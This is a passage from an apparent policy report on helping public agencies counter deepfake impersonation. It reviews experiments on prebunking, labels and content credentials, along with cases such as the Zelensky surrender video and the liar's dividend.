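Prebunking a specific claim has better evidence, mostly from elections. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) compared prebunking with corrections from people who had a political reason not to make them. Before the 2022 midterm elections, some of the 3,772 American participants read articles in which Republican judges and officials confirmed that Joe Biden had won in 2020. Others read a forewarning about election rumors and four articles from the government's cybersecurity agency on how election officials protect drop boxes, postal ballots, voting machines and voter lists. A control group read about subjects such as cooking sauces and hiking.

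Both kinds of message worked right away. The share of people who said Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner was 71.8% in the control group, 76.1% after the Republican statements and 75.4% after prebunking. Among Republicans, it rose from 32.5% to 43.8% after the Republican statements and to 38.5% after prebunking. Weeks later, only prebunking still reduced beliefs about fraud, and only on some of the questions.

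In a survey of 2,949 people in Brazil after the 2022 election, prebunking improved all nine outcomes. The other message tested, mostly statements by allies of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, improved fewer. The share who believed false statements about the election was 29.4% in the control group, 27.3% after the allies' statements and 23.6% after prebunking.

The most useful experiment for an agency is from January 2023, when Carey and colleagues gave Americans facts about election security with or without a forewarning that politically motivated groups were trying to confuse voters. Belief in false claims was 19.5% in the control group, 12.3% with the forewarning and 10.6% without it. Among Republicans, the figures were 41.3%, 24.4% and 19.7%. The facts alone also raised confidence in the next election and reduced beliefs about fraud, but the version with the forewarning had no significant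 effect on either.

Carey and colleagues conclude that the facts made the message effective. The versions with and without the forewarning differed significantly on only a few measures, so the experiment is better evidence that the forewarning was unnecessary than that it did harm. Still, the forewarning is essential in inoculation theory, and here it added nothing. It may have annoyed some Republicans, who tend to regard fact-checkers as biased.

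These participants had probably heard the fraud claims many times, so the messages worked partly as ordinary corrections. The survey also kept each article on the screen for at least ten seconds and quizzed people about it, which no public notice can do.

Even so, the result suggests that an agency can do a lot without repeating a false claim by publishing facts about how it works, such as where the governor's orders appear or that the FBI's complaint center has no social media presence.

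*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could write the prebunking. Shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, 5,432 registered voters either read an article written by GPT-4o or talked to a GPT-4o chatbot. Some received material refuting rumors about dead people on voter lists or votes by non-citizens, and the rest received material on other topics, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two short published articles that spread the rumors and rated their agreement with them from 0 to 10.

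People who had not received the prebunking moved about 0.19 points toward the rumors after reading the articles, while those who had received it moved 0.13 points away. The 0.32-point difference was still 0.20 points when researchers recontacted people after the election. The chatbot did not clearly outperform the much cheaper prebunking article, but only about one person in nine read that article, so the study might have missed a small difference.

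Prebunking one set of rumors also lowered belief in the other set, by 0.48 points right away and 0.44 later, a larger effect than on the rumors it addressed. This may be because participants had not recently read articles promoting the other set. Nyhan and colleagues, reviewing earlier American studies, had concluded that corrections work best on the exact claim they address and do not necessarily protect people more broadly. The two findings may be compatible, since rumors about dead voters and non-citizen voters are closely related claims about illegal votes. Nobody has shown that a warning about a fake bonfire ban would help against a fake toll notice.

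The effects are modest, a third of a point on an 11-point scale, and were measured in people who saw the rumor within minutes of the warning. An agency would probably struggle to issue its warning even within a week of the rumor.

### Ukraine's warning about a surrender video

The best-known warning about a predicted deepfake came from Ukraine's Land Forces on March 2, 2022, six days after Russia's full-scale invasion began. They posted on Facebook that people might see President Zelensky on television announcing a surrender, and that the video would be fake. *Russia will use deep-fake about Ukraine's capitulation* (2022), from the Ukrainian media organization IMI, reported the same warning from the government's Center for Countering Disinformation on the morning of March 3. The center said the aim would be to sow panic and persuade Ukrainian troops to surrender.

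Military intelligence issued its own warning, which Balachuk (2022) reported in *Intelligence* the same day. The agency said it had information that the video could show Zelensky's face, explained how deepfakes work and joked that Ukrainians had "already stocked up on popcorn" for the Russian masterpiece. The message warned people in advance, described the fake and gave them a reason to reject it, so it was close to a textbook inoculation.

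The deepfake of Zelensky telling soldiers to surrender appeared on March 16, two weeks after the Land Forces' post. Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022) reports that the lip movements were passable, but viewers noticed the wrong accent and an unnatural head and voice. The hacked news ticker on Ukraine 24 also claimed that Zelensky had fled Kyiv. According to Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022), the channel told its Facebook followers that the message was fake and added, "we have repeatedly warned about this."

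Holroyd and Olorunselu (2022) reported in *Deepfake Zelenskyy surrender video is the 'first intentionally used' in Ukraine war* that one copy of the fake video had received more than 120,000 views on Twitter. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed it, while accounts on the Russian network VKontakte spread it further.

Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said the deepfake failed partly because it was poorly made, but also because Ukraine had done "a masterful job" of warning people and then rebutting it. He saw this as a model for politicians elsewhere in some situations.

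Ukraine's advance warning about a fake surrender video is a good model, but we can't tell from this case how much the warning achieved. The video was crude, although the Land Forces had predicted one almost impossible to distinguish from reality. Zelensky replied within hours, the platforms acted quickly, and Ukrainians at war had strong reasons to hope that the surrender was fake. Any of these might have been enough to make the video fail. Nobody seems to have surveyed how many Ukrainians believed it, or compared people who had heard the warning with people who hadn't. Few people outside Ukraine would remember the video if it had failed without a warning, so well-known cases like this one may make warnings look more effective than they are.

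Fakes have also improved. Taran, who heads a Ukrainian training center for drone operators, describes a video from the Winter Olympics in February 2026 that BBC Verify traced to a Russian network. It opened with a real press conference by Kirsty Coventry, president of the International Olympic Committee, then switched to an AI copy of her voice insulting Ukrainian athletes. A viewer who recognized the opening as real might well have stopped looking for flaws.

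### When a prediction is worth the exposure

Anyone who read the Ukrainian warnings learned about a surrender video that did not yet exist. If the video had never appeared, the warnings would have exposed people to the idea of a surrender without any benefit.

We can adapt the formula for the sheriff's post to this choice. Suppose a warning reaches N people, none of whom has met the claim, and a share q of them misremember it and come to believe it. The fake appears later with probability p, a share r of the audience sees it, and the warning lowers belief among those viewers by w. On average, the number of believers changes by

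N(q − prw).

So the warning reduces belief if q is smaller than prw. For w, we can use the 39.4-point drop that a specific warning produced in the experiment on John Carter. That warning came moments before the video, though, and an earlier one would probably have a smaller effect.

If officials think a fake has an even chance of appearing and that half the country would see it, prw is about 10%. The experiments with newcomers suggest that q is well below that, and a fake surrender announcement could cost lives, so Ukraine's decision to warn people looks sound. But suppose a mayor is vaguely worried about a deepfake bribery video that has a 1% chance of appearing and would reach a tenth of the town. A warning would then do more harm than good if more than about one person in 2,500 came away believing in the bribe. None of the experiments could have detected a risk that small. The mayor would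 do better to tell people where to find genuine statements, and to deny a bribery video only once there is a specific fake to deny.

An agency with good reason to expect a particular fake should describe it in enough detail for people to recognize it. In the experiments by Nibat and colleagues, the "false" labels that protected people appeared on the stories themselves, so participants could connect a label to its story when they saw the story again. "Beware of fake videos of the president" would have been a safer warning than one predicting a surrender, but a soldier who saw the surrender video might not have connected it to the warning.

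### Making a warning last

Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarizes five experiments by Maertens and colleagues, which measured how quickly inoculation wears off in 11,759 Americans. A text about the scientific consensus on climate change may still have worked a little after 30 days, but the evidence was inconclusive. The effect of a game in which people practiced spreading misinformation was no longer significant after nine days. A video about emotional manipulation still worked after 30 days, and a 30-second version did as well as one nearly two minutes long. All three effects dropped most sharply in the first few days.

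People who remembered more of the message resisted misinformation for longer. Their motivation to resist mattered too, but less. This fits the experiments by Carey and colleagues, in which the facts seemed to matter more than the forewarning.

Some participants also received a booster after about ten days. In the final video experiment, a reminder of how to spot manipulation preserved the full original effect at 30 days. Showing the first video again, or repeating the warning without the advice, preserved about 86% of it. In the text and game experiments, the boosters' benefit was not statistically significant. One experiment had lost up to 60% of its participants by the end, so small differences between boosters may not be reliable.

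A reminder should therefore probably repeat the advice without repeating the warning. Ten days after a campaign about impersonation, a county could post "Check our website before you act on a notice", which adds no exposure to the impersonation.

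## Can content credentials show which messages are genuine?

A county can remind residents to check its website, but most notices and clips reach people through feeds or messages from friends, where nothing shows which office made the file. Content credentials store that information in the file. Anyone whose copy still has its credential can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. But most platforms remove credentials when people upload files, so for now a missing credential is weak evidence that a clip is fake.

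### How signing works

A content credential is a signed package of information, usually stored inside the photo, video, recording or document it describes. C2PA, the coalition behind the open standard for these credentials, calls each one a manifest.

A manifest contains assertions, which are statements about the file, such as when it was made, with which tools, and whether AI was involved. In an example from C2PA (2026), a camera writes a manifest for a photograph, with details of the camera, a small copy of the picture and some hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different code, and in practice nobody can make another file with the same code. The hash therefore ties the manifest to one exact version of the photograph.

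The camera or editing program lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs it with a private key, which the signer keeps secret. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to make a new one. A certificate, like the ones websites use, links the public key to a named company or organization, and C2PA keeps a list of the authorities whose certificates software should trust. An independent service can also add a timestamp as evidence of when the signature existed.

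If someone later edits the photograph with a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest that records the changes and keeps the earlier one in the history. The record can have gaps. In C2PA's example, a person crops a picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, so the crop isn't recorded. Whoever signs the picture next implicitly vouches for the crop.

A viewer's software finds the newest manifest, uses the public key to check the signature, and looks for the certificate's issuer on the trust list. It then recalculates the file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If every check passes, the software can show an icon, the signer's name, and the list of edits.

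None of these steps tests whether the content is true, and a minister can sign a false statement. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a research review, warns that viewers may take a credible record of a file's history as proof that what the file shows is true.

A signature may also come from a different organization than viewers expect. *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension to the standard, says that the signature comes from the company whose software or hardware created the manifest. If a ministry edits a video in a commercial program, the signature may identify only the program's maker. The extension lets the ministry add a signed statement proving that it controls a particular identity and describing its role in making the video. Without this statement or its own signing certificate, a ministry could publish properly signed videos that nobody could trace to it.

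### What a watermark adds

An invisible watermark is a pattern that software adds to a file's pixels or sound. It is too faint for people to notice, but a detector can read it. A watermark in a picture may survive a screenshot, which removes any credential stored beside the picture.

C2PA's standard uses watermarks to recover lost credentials. The publisher stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository and puts a reference to that copy in the watermark. If software finds no credential in a file, it can read the watermark and fetch the manifest. It can also calculate a "fingerprint" from the file's general look or sound and search the repository for a close match. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) treats a valid manifest, or a watermark that leads to one, as the most reliable evidence that a verification tool can display.

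AI companies use watermarks to mark what their tools generate, not to show that a message is genuine. Google puts its SynthID watermark in the output of its own AI products, and Gizmodo reports that OpenAI uses it for images too. If a ministry finds this watermark in a fake of its minister, it has good evidence for saying "Somebody used AI" in its correction. Finding no watermark proves little, because the forger may have used a tool that doesn't add one. Detectors also make mistakes. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found detectors for six of the 13 AI companies it checked and fooled all but one of them.

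### Four copies of one speech

Suppose Clara Venn's ministry had signed the video of her March 3 speech on hospital funding with its own certificate before posting it on its website.

Someone who downloads that video and checks it sees that the ministry signed it and that the file hasn't changed. They know that the ministry published these words, but they still have to judge whether the hospital figures are right.

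If a forger uses AI to change the words in a ministry's video but leaves the credential in the file, the hash no longer matches and the software reports a problem. The viewer learns that the file differs from the ministry's version but not how, since compressing the video would cause the same mismatch. A sensible forger would remove the credential or replace it with one signed under another name. If it is replaced, the software might show a valid signature, and the viewer would have to read the signer's name to notice that it isn't the ministry.

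Suppose a friend posts the genuine speech on a social network, which compresses the video and drops the credential, so the viewer has nothing to check. If the ministry added a watermark, suitable software may recover the credential. Otherwise, the viewer has to look for the speech on the ministry's website.

The last viewer receives a fake that nobody signed and finds no credential to check, just as with the genuine speech that lost its credential.

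If the forger built the fake from the ministry's video, the fake might inherit its watermark, which would lead software to the manifest for the real speech. Playing the real speech beside the fake would correct the viewer without a public announcement. But if the software displayed only the ministry's name, the forgery would seem to come from the ministry. Software therefore needs to distinguish between a watermark match, which finds a related file, and a hash match, which shows that the file is unchanged.

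### What a missing credential means

Suppose that the ministry signs everything it publishes, that forgeries never carry its credential, and that of 2,000 clips of the minister, half are genuine and half are fake.

Suppose there are 1,000 genuine clips and 1,000 fakes, and none of the fakes has a credential. If 30% of the genuine clips keep their credentials, 700 have none, so a clip without a credential has a 59% chance of being fake (1,000 ÷ 1,700). That is only slightly higher than the 50% chance before the check. If 95% of the genuine clips keep their credentials, only 50 have none, and the chance rises to 95% (1,000 ÷ 1,050).

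More generally, if a share p of clips is fake and a share k of genuine copies keep their credentials, the probability that a clip without one is fake is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − k)).

The answer also depends on how common fakes were to begin with:

| Genuine copies that keep the credential | If 10% of clips are fake | If 50% are fake | If 90% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 30% | 14% | 59% | 93% |
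| 95% | 69% | 95% | 99% |

Even at 95%, a clip of an official whom forgers rarely impersonate has nearly a one-in-three chance of being genuine despite its missing credential.

The ministry also has to sign consistently. If it signs only half of its videos and 95% of those keep their credentials, 47.5% of its genuine clips have credentials. If real and fake clips are equally likely, the probability that a clip without credentials is fake is then 66%, compared with 95% if the ministry signs every video.

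An average can also mislead viewers, because some sites preserve credentials and others don't. Suppose that 30% of clips, real and fake alike, appear on sites that preserve every credential, and the rest appear on sites that remove them all. The overall probability that an unsigned clip is fake is still 59%, but it is 100% on the sites that preserve credentials and remains 50% on the others. Viewers therefore need to know whether the site they are using preserves credentials.

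*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a manifest "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent". That is a fair description while uploads, screenshots and re-encoding remove most credentials. If nearly all genuine clips from an agency kept their credentials, a missing credential would be evidence against a clip attributed to that agency. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, because signing is optional and it doesn't want people to treat unsigned media as inferior.

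### Who signs, and who strips

Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera that could sign its photographs, and Google's Pixel phones now use the C2PA standard. Apple chose a separate system, Reference Image, for the iPhone 18 Pro, announced in September 2026. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that the camera sensor signs the raw data before any other part of the phone can change it. If the owner wants a Reference Image, Apple's servers check that signature, turn the data into a viewable picture and add Apple's signature. The owner can still edit the ordinary photo, and a viewer can compare it with the Reference Image.

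Apple puts the same signature on every Reference Image, which protects photographers who need to stay anonymous but doesn't identify the photographer. A newspaper could use the signature to back up a photograph of a sheriff, but a sheriff's office couldn't use it to show that a notice came from the office. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) also reports software developers' objection that somebody could photograph a fake on a screen. The signature would correctly show that the sensor captured the scene, even though the scene was a monitor. Gregory notes that the technical paper doesn't specify whether Apple's fraud checks look for this. At launch, the feature was unavailable in China, and iPhone owners in the European Union couldn't take Reference Images.

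Some governments are testing content credentials on their own material. On October 6, 2026, the British government announced a trial on some of its digital content over the following weeks. According to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, members of the public, journalists and fact-checkers can check a file with free tools such as Adobe's Inspect. Arizona's Secretary of State has run a similar pilot.

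Platforms are the weakest link. In a Washington Post test republished by the AI Incident Database, all eight large social platforms tested removed the credential from an AI-generated video. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was AI-generated, in a description they had to open. If platforms treat genuine videos the same way, the ministry's k on them is zero, and the lack of a credential there doesn't make a clip more suspicious.

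Platforms did slightly better in audits of AI labels, though these audits measure whether platforms recognize AI content, not whether they preserve a ministry's credential. In October 2025 Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labeled 169 of them. In a second audit, published in March 2026, Indicator found that LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67% of the AI content, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images.

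Part of the problem is that platforms look for different signals. IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, says OpenAI and Google both record AI use in C2PA manifests, but Pinterest recognized only OpenAI's. Instagram recognized some images from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, because Meta recorded the information in a different part of the file.

A company's membership in C2PA doesn't by itself show which messages are genuine. OpenAI joined the coalition's steering committee in 2024, and *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (The News International, 2026) reports that TikTok took a seat in July. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on December 2 that Instagram was making creators more responsible for labeling their own AI content. That may work for honest creators, but someone impersonating a governor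 won't label the message as AI-generated.

### Stolen keys and expired certificates

A forgery can carry a genuine credential. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), describes how Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, so software should have rejected anything signed with it. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid. Another tool reported it as invalid, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

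The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional, partly to protect privacy, since a check can reveal to an outside server what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues think the check should be required and that software could do it by downloading lists of revoked certificates, which reveals less.

Golaszewski and colleagues also found that an attacker can replace a timestamp without the software detecting it. A Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location outside the part of the file that the hash protects, so the researchers could change a photograph's recorded location, and a checking tool displayed the false one. C2PA certifies products based largely on what their makers report, without examining the source code. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, incorporated some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, addressed none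 of their remaining concerns. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

A small number of forged credentials would, on average, do limited damage to the ministry. Suppose that one fake in 100 carried a valid credential in the ministry's name, and that real and fake clips were still equally common. About 3% of signed clips would then be fake if 30% of genuine copies kept their credentials, and about 1% if 95% did. These averages understate the danger, because forgers would presumably save a stolen key for an important occasion, such as a false announcement on the eve of an election.

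Credentials can also fail on genuine files. An image from Arizona's pilot passed the checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Signed media become impossible to verify partly because certificates expire. C2PA intends a signature with a trusted timestamp to remain checkable indefinitely, but an agency should test its archive regularly rather than assume that this has worked. US election offices must keep federal election records for 22 months, which is longer than the Arizona image remained verifiable.

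### Do people notice and understand credentials?

Feng and colleagues published an early experiment in 2023 with 595 participants in the United States and Britain. Information about where a picture or video came from often made participants trust deceptive media less, especially when it showed that several images had been combined. But when the information was incomplete or invalid, it led some participants to disbelieve honest media. An election office whose credentials have expired could likewise lead some people to disbelieve its genuine messages.

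Most of the newer experiments have tested plain AI labels, which take less effort to understand than a record of signers and edits. The largest study, *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025, PNAS Nexus), reports two experiments conducted in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post containing a misleading AI-generated image that had circulated online, with either no label or one of several labels beneath it. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, completed an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claims.

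Every label reduced belief. Together, the labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second, and lowered intentions to share by 0.15 and 0.11. With a reduction of 0.25 standard deviations, someone who saw a label would believe the claim less than someone who saw none about 57% of the time.

The wording made a difference, particularly to sharing. These are some results from the first experiment, in standard deviations:

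| Label | Change in belief |
|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | −0.14 |
| "False" | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | −0.27 |

The "AI-generated" label reduced people's intention to share by only 0.04, which could easily be chance, whereas the "False" and "Manipulated" labels clearly reduced it. In the second experiment, the "AI-generated" label alone again had no significant effect on sharing (−0.07). An "AI-generated" label that included a warning that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 compared with no label, more than any other label did.

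A viewer who learns that a video of the governor is AI-generated may believe it a little less but still share it, perhaps because it's funny, and each share exposes more people to the fake. An impersonated official who asks a platform for a label should therefore ask for one that calls the item false or manipulated, not just AI-generated.

Participants only reported what they would do, and images of an arrested politician or a dressed-up pope may not produce the same reactions as a dull forged notice. Some participants said they had missed the label at first, even though they were looking at a single post. In a crowded feed, more people would probably miss it, and even more would miss a credential that takes several clicks to open.

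A ministry's credential marks a message as real, and people also seem less likely to remember that kind of label than one that marks a fake. In an experiment by Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024), *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, 204 participants watched accurately labeled genuine and deepfake videos of Joe Biden and later tried to remember which statements were real and which were fake. They were right about 93.8% of the deepfakes but only 84.2% of the genuine videos, and tended to call videos fake when unsure.

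In *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026), incentives made people better at judging posts with images and more likely to check them, as measured partly by right-clicks on the images. This suggests that credentials will mostly help people with a strong motive to check, such as a reporter on deadline or a parent who has just heard that vaccinations are canceled.

Designers are also trying more detailed displays. The simulated feed in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) shows which parts of an image AI generated or altered, along with information about the account's record. That could help when someone adds a forged seal to a real photograph, because a single "AI" label wouldn't show viewers which part to distrust.

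### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, although the European Commission had proposed giving AI tools already on the market extra time to comply with the marking rule. Companies that provide image, audio, video or text generators must mark the output in a form software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with lighter rules for obvious art and satire. The act doesn't require publishers to use C2PA. *Drupal and C2PA* (Pagano, 2026), a web developer's guide, explains that the publisher's duty is the visible label and that a signature is extra evidence.

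This rule might require a ministry to put an AI label on its own genuine videos, such as one that uses AI to make Clara Venn appear to speak another language. A credential could help, since it can show both that AI altered the voice and that the ministry signed the video.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in September 2024, took effect on August 2, 2026, after lawmakers postponed it from January. Companies whose AI tools have more than a million monthly users must offer a free detection tool, put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their tools generate, and let users add a visible one. YouTube, Meta and TikTok have their own labeling rules for creators. Addicting Info's *How to label AI-generated content* describes these rules and the California law.

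An amendment to the California law could matter more to impersonated officials. From January 1, 2027, it will require large platforms to show users any standard provenance data they find in a post and forbid them to knowingly remove it. If platforms comply, a much larger share of genuine clips could keep their credentials, and a missing credential could become useful evidence that a clip is fake. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones will have to let buyers include such data in what they capture.

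Neither law stops a forger who uses a tool it doesn't cover. The laws could also create privacy problems. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, describes a scenario from the human rights group Witness in which a filmmaker sends footage anonymously to reporters. Her editing software had asked for her name when she installed it, and the file's credential could identify her. An agency that signs videos can avoid a similar problem by naming the office in the credential instead of the employee who filmed them.

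### A signed denial

Credentials are useful for corrections mainly because people can check them without seeing the fake. If the sheriff's office signs a video in which the sheriff confirms that bonfires are allowed, a newsroom can verify that the video came from the office and hasn't been altered. People who never saw the forgery won't learn about it from the credential's icon. The office can also sign written notices, because the standard covers PDF files and, since version 2.3, plain text files.

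A reporter who reads a denial on the county's official website already has good reason to think it's authentic, because a browser checks the site's certificate much as software checks a credential. A credential helps when the denial leaves the website, for example as an email attachment to a newspaper. On social media, where most of the public would see the denial, the platform may remove the credential, so the statement should still include the address of the page where people can find the original.

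Credentials could also support the explanation that somebody altered Clara Venn's March 3 speech. A skeptic might suspect that the ministry recorded the "original" after the fake appeared. A trusted timestamp from March 3 could answer that suspicion, but attackers can replace timestamps. Until C2PA fixes this weakness, a television station's own recording of the speech would be better evidence.

An agency that wants to use credentials should start signing its messages routinely before it needs to, because a missing credential means little unless most of its genuine messages have one. It should protect its private key at least as carefully as its social media passwords, because whoever steals the key could sign a false denial of a real announcement.

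Signing a denial can't make it more believable to someone who thinks the official is lying. If a deepfake shows the police chief admitting he took money, his signed denial proves only that he denies it. About half of the people who accepted that John Carter's confession was a deepfake still judged him guilty. A valid signature on his reply would have given them no new reason to change their minds.

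## Do warnings and labels make people doubt genuine recordings?

Politicians have called genuine recordings fake, so people are sometimes right to suspect that an official is lying about a deepfake. That excuse may sound more plausible the more people hear about deepfakes. Warnings and labels also change how people judge the other posts they see. Recent experiments suggest that these side effects are mostly small. But politicians gain support by calling true reports fake, which makes it harder for honest officials to be believed when they deny a fake recording.

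### General suspicion

Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, use a simple model that shows how a generic warning could make people distrust genuine videos. Suppose a share p of videos is fake, and a viewer recognizes a fraction a of the fakes and a fraction b of the genuine videos. When she decides that a video is fake, the probability that she is right is

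pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)).

If she is only guessing, a and b are both one half, and the formula reduces to p. Watching the video has taught her nothing, so she relies on how common she thinks fakes are. A warning that raises this estimate without helping her spot fakes will make her doubt every video, real or fake.

In one experiment, 1,093 people in Britain watched five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Among those who saw four genuine clips and a deepfake without any warning, 32.9% noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only genuine clips. A third group read a warning beforehand that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake. Nearly half of this group picked more than one clip, and 21.6% picked just the deepfake, close to the 20% expected from choosing one clip at random.

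This is weak evidence that warnings cause distrust. The words "at least one" encouraged people to name several clips, and the groups without a warning answered a different question. The experiment also took place earlier, when only about 36% of the unwarned viewers of genuine clips had heard of deepfakes. However, Lewis and colleagues cite a more direct test by Ternovski and others, in which a generic warning made people disbelieve both real and fake videos.

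Newer results are more reassuring about unlabeled material. The short tips that Geissler and colleagues tested didn't make people more suspicious of real images, perhaps because they described specific visual errors instead of urging general caution. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) covers an experiment with a representative sample of British adults. Those who saw an article labeled as AI-generated thought it less accurate but did not become more concerned about misinformation in general.

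The clearer harm is to true posts that carry a label. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in Europe and the United States. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had real photographs, and both kinds appeared with true and false claims. One group saw no labels, one saw a correct label on every AI-generated image, and one saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

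The labels made people slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI-generated images. They rejected 84.9% of these claims when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated images, and more likely to believe false claims with real photographs. They seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, although it only described how the image was made. Their ability to tell true claims from false ones fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41 on a scale where 0 means guessing. People relied on the labels even when some were wrong. Labels made no difference to belief in true claims with real photographs, which should have fallen if the labels had made people more suspicious in general.

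*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same problem in two experiments with 11,044 people, where labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in political news posts even when the posts were true. The Debrief, a science news site, describes a study in which 433 people rated posts about health and food safety, and an AI label made true posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. The study used only eight posts, so the result needs repeating.

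An agency can avoid most of this doubt by not illustrating its own notices with AI-generated pictures. It has less control over whether a platform wrongly labels one of its genuine recordings.

### The implied truth effect

If a platform labels some fakes, people may assume that somebody has checked the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed that a perfectly rational reader would reason this way. Suppose that a share p of posts is fake, that a reader thinks checkers label a share c of the fakes, and that checkers never make mistakes. For her, the probability that an unlabeled post is genuine is

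(1 − p) ÷ ((1 − p) + p(1 − c)).

If half of all posts are fake and a reader thinks checkers catch 30% of the fakes, then by her reckoning an unlabeled post has a 59% chance of being genuine, up from 50% without any labeling. The calculation is like the one for missing credentials, except that the missing mark counts in the post's favor instead of against it. The size of the increase depends on the share of fakes she thinks checkers catch, which may be far more than they do.

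In one experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the perceived accuracy of the tagged headlines by about 0.032 and raised that of the untagged headlines by about 0.011.

A second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. It used a more noticeable "FALSE" tag and produced the same pattern. But when some of the true headlines carried a "TRUE" tag, the implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. The model predicts this, because readers who know that checkers also tag headlines they have verified can tell that an untagged one hasn't been checked.

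Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for the same effect with pictures. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether each event had happened. Two groups saw three of the six AI images labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Both labels made the labeled images seem less authentic, by about 0.27 standard deviations, while unlabeled images seemed more authentic, by 0.057 standard deviations. The gain was clear for the real photographs, at 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, but for the unlabeled AI images it was 0.011, small enough to be chance.

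So part of the effect may be a benefit, since people became more willing to trust real photographs. Whether labeling raises or lowers belief in fakes overall depends on how many of them are labeled. On the 0-to-1 scale, a label lowered belief in an AI image by about 0.09, while the spillover raised belief in each unlabeled image by about 0.019. If these figures held at every level of coverage, a platform would have to label at least 17% of its fakes to avoid increasing the average belief in them. That threshold is about 11% using the smaller spillover figure for unlabeled AI images, and about 26% for Pennycook and colleagues' disputed headlines.

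In both experiments, half of the fakes had a label. Real coverage is sometimes lower, and Instagram's was about 14% in Indicator's audit. The spillover would probably shrink with coverage, because people who rarely see a label have little reason to think that anyone is checking.

### Which effect wins?

A reader who sees a label may infer that fakes are common and become more suspicious of recordings in general. She may at the same time infer that checkers are catching the fakes, and so trust unlabeled recordings more.

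Suppose a resident thinks that 10% of clips are fake and that nobody checks them, so she gives an ordinary clip a 90% chance of being genuine. Then she sees several labels and decides that 30% of clips are fake. If she thinks checkers catch half of the fakes, the formula gives an unlabeled clip an 82% chance of being genuine, so the labels have made her more suspicious. If she thinks they catch 80%, the formula gives 92%, so the labels have made her more trusting. The two effects cancel out when she thinks checkers catch about 74%.

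This explanation fits the evidence fairly well. Generic warnings give no sign that anyone has checked anything, so we would expect them only to add suspicion. When half of the fakes in a short series of posts are labeled, the checking looks thorough, and in experiments that did this, people trusted unlabeled posts more. Nobody seems to have compared generic warnings with labels while also measuring how many fakes people thought the checkers had caught.

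Denials from an agency may work in the same way, although this is untested. If a sheriff's office denounces every fake it notices, residents learn to expect a denial, so its silence about the next one may look like confirmation. This is a drawback of the otherwise sensible advice to ignore obscure fakes. The office can reduce the risk by saying that it doesn't answer every fake. It can also keep a complete public list of its real notices, which would identify genuine messages as the "TRUE" tag does and, unlike a list of fakes, wouldn't expose anyone to a forgery. Signed originals could also identify real notices if platforms kept the signatures.

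### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by calling a genuine recording fake. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of himself making derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine. A person's opponents can also raise the suspicion. In Gabon, an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped prompt a failed coup. Both examples come from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports the main experiments on whether falsely calling a recording fake works.

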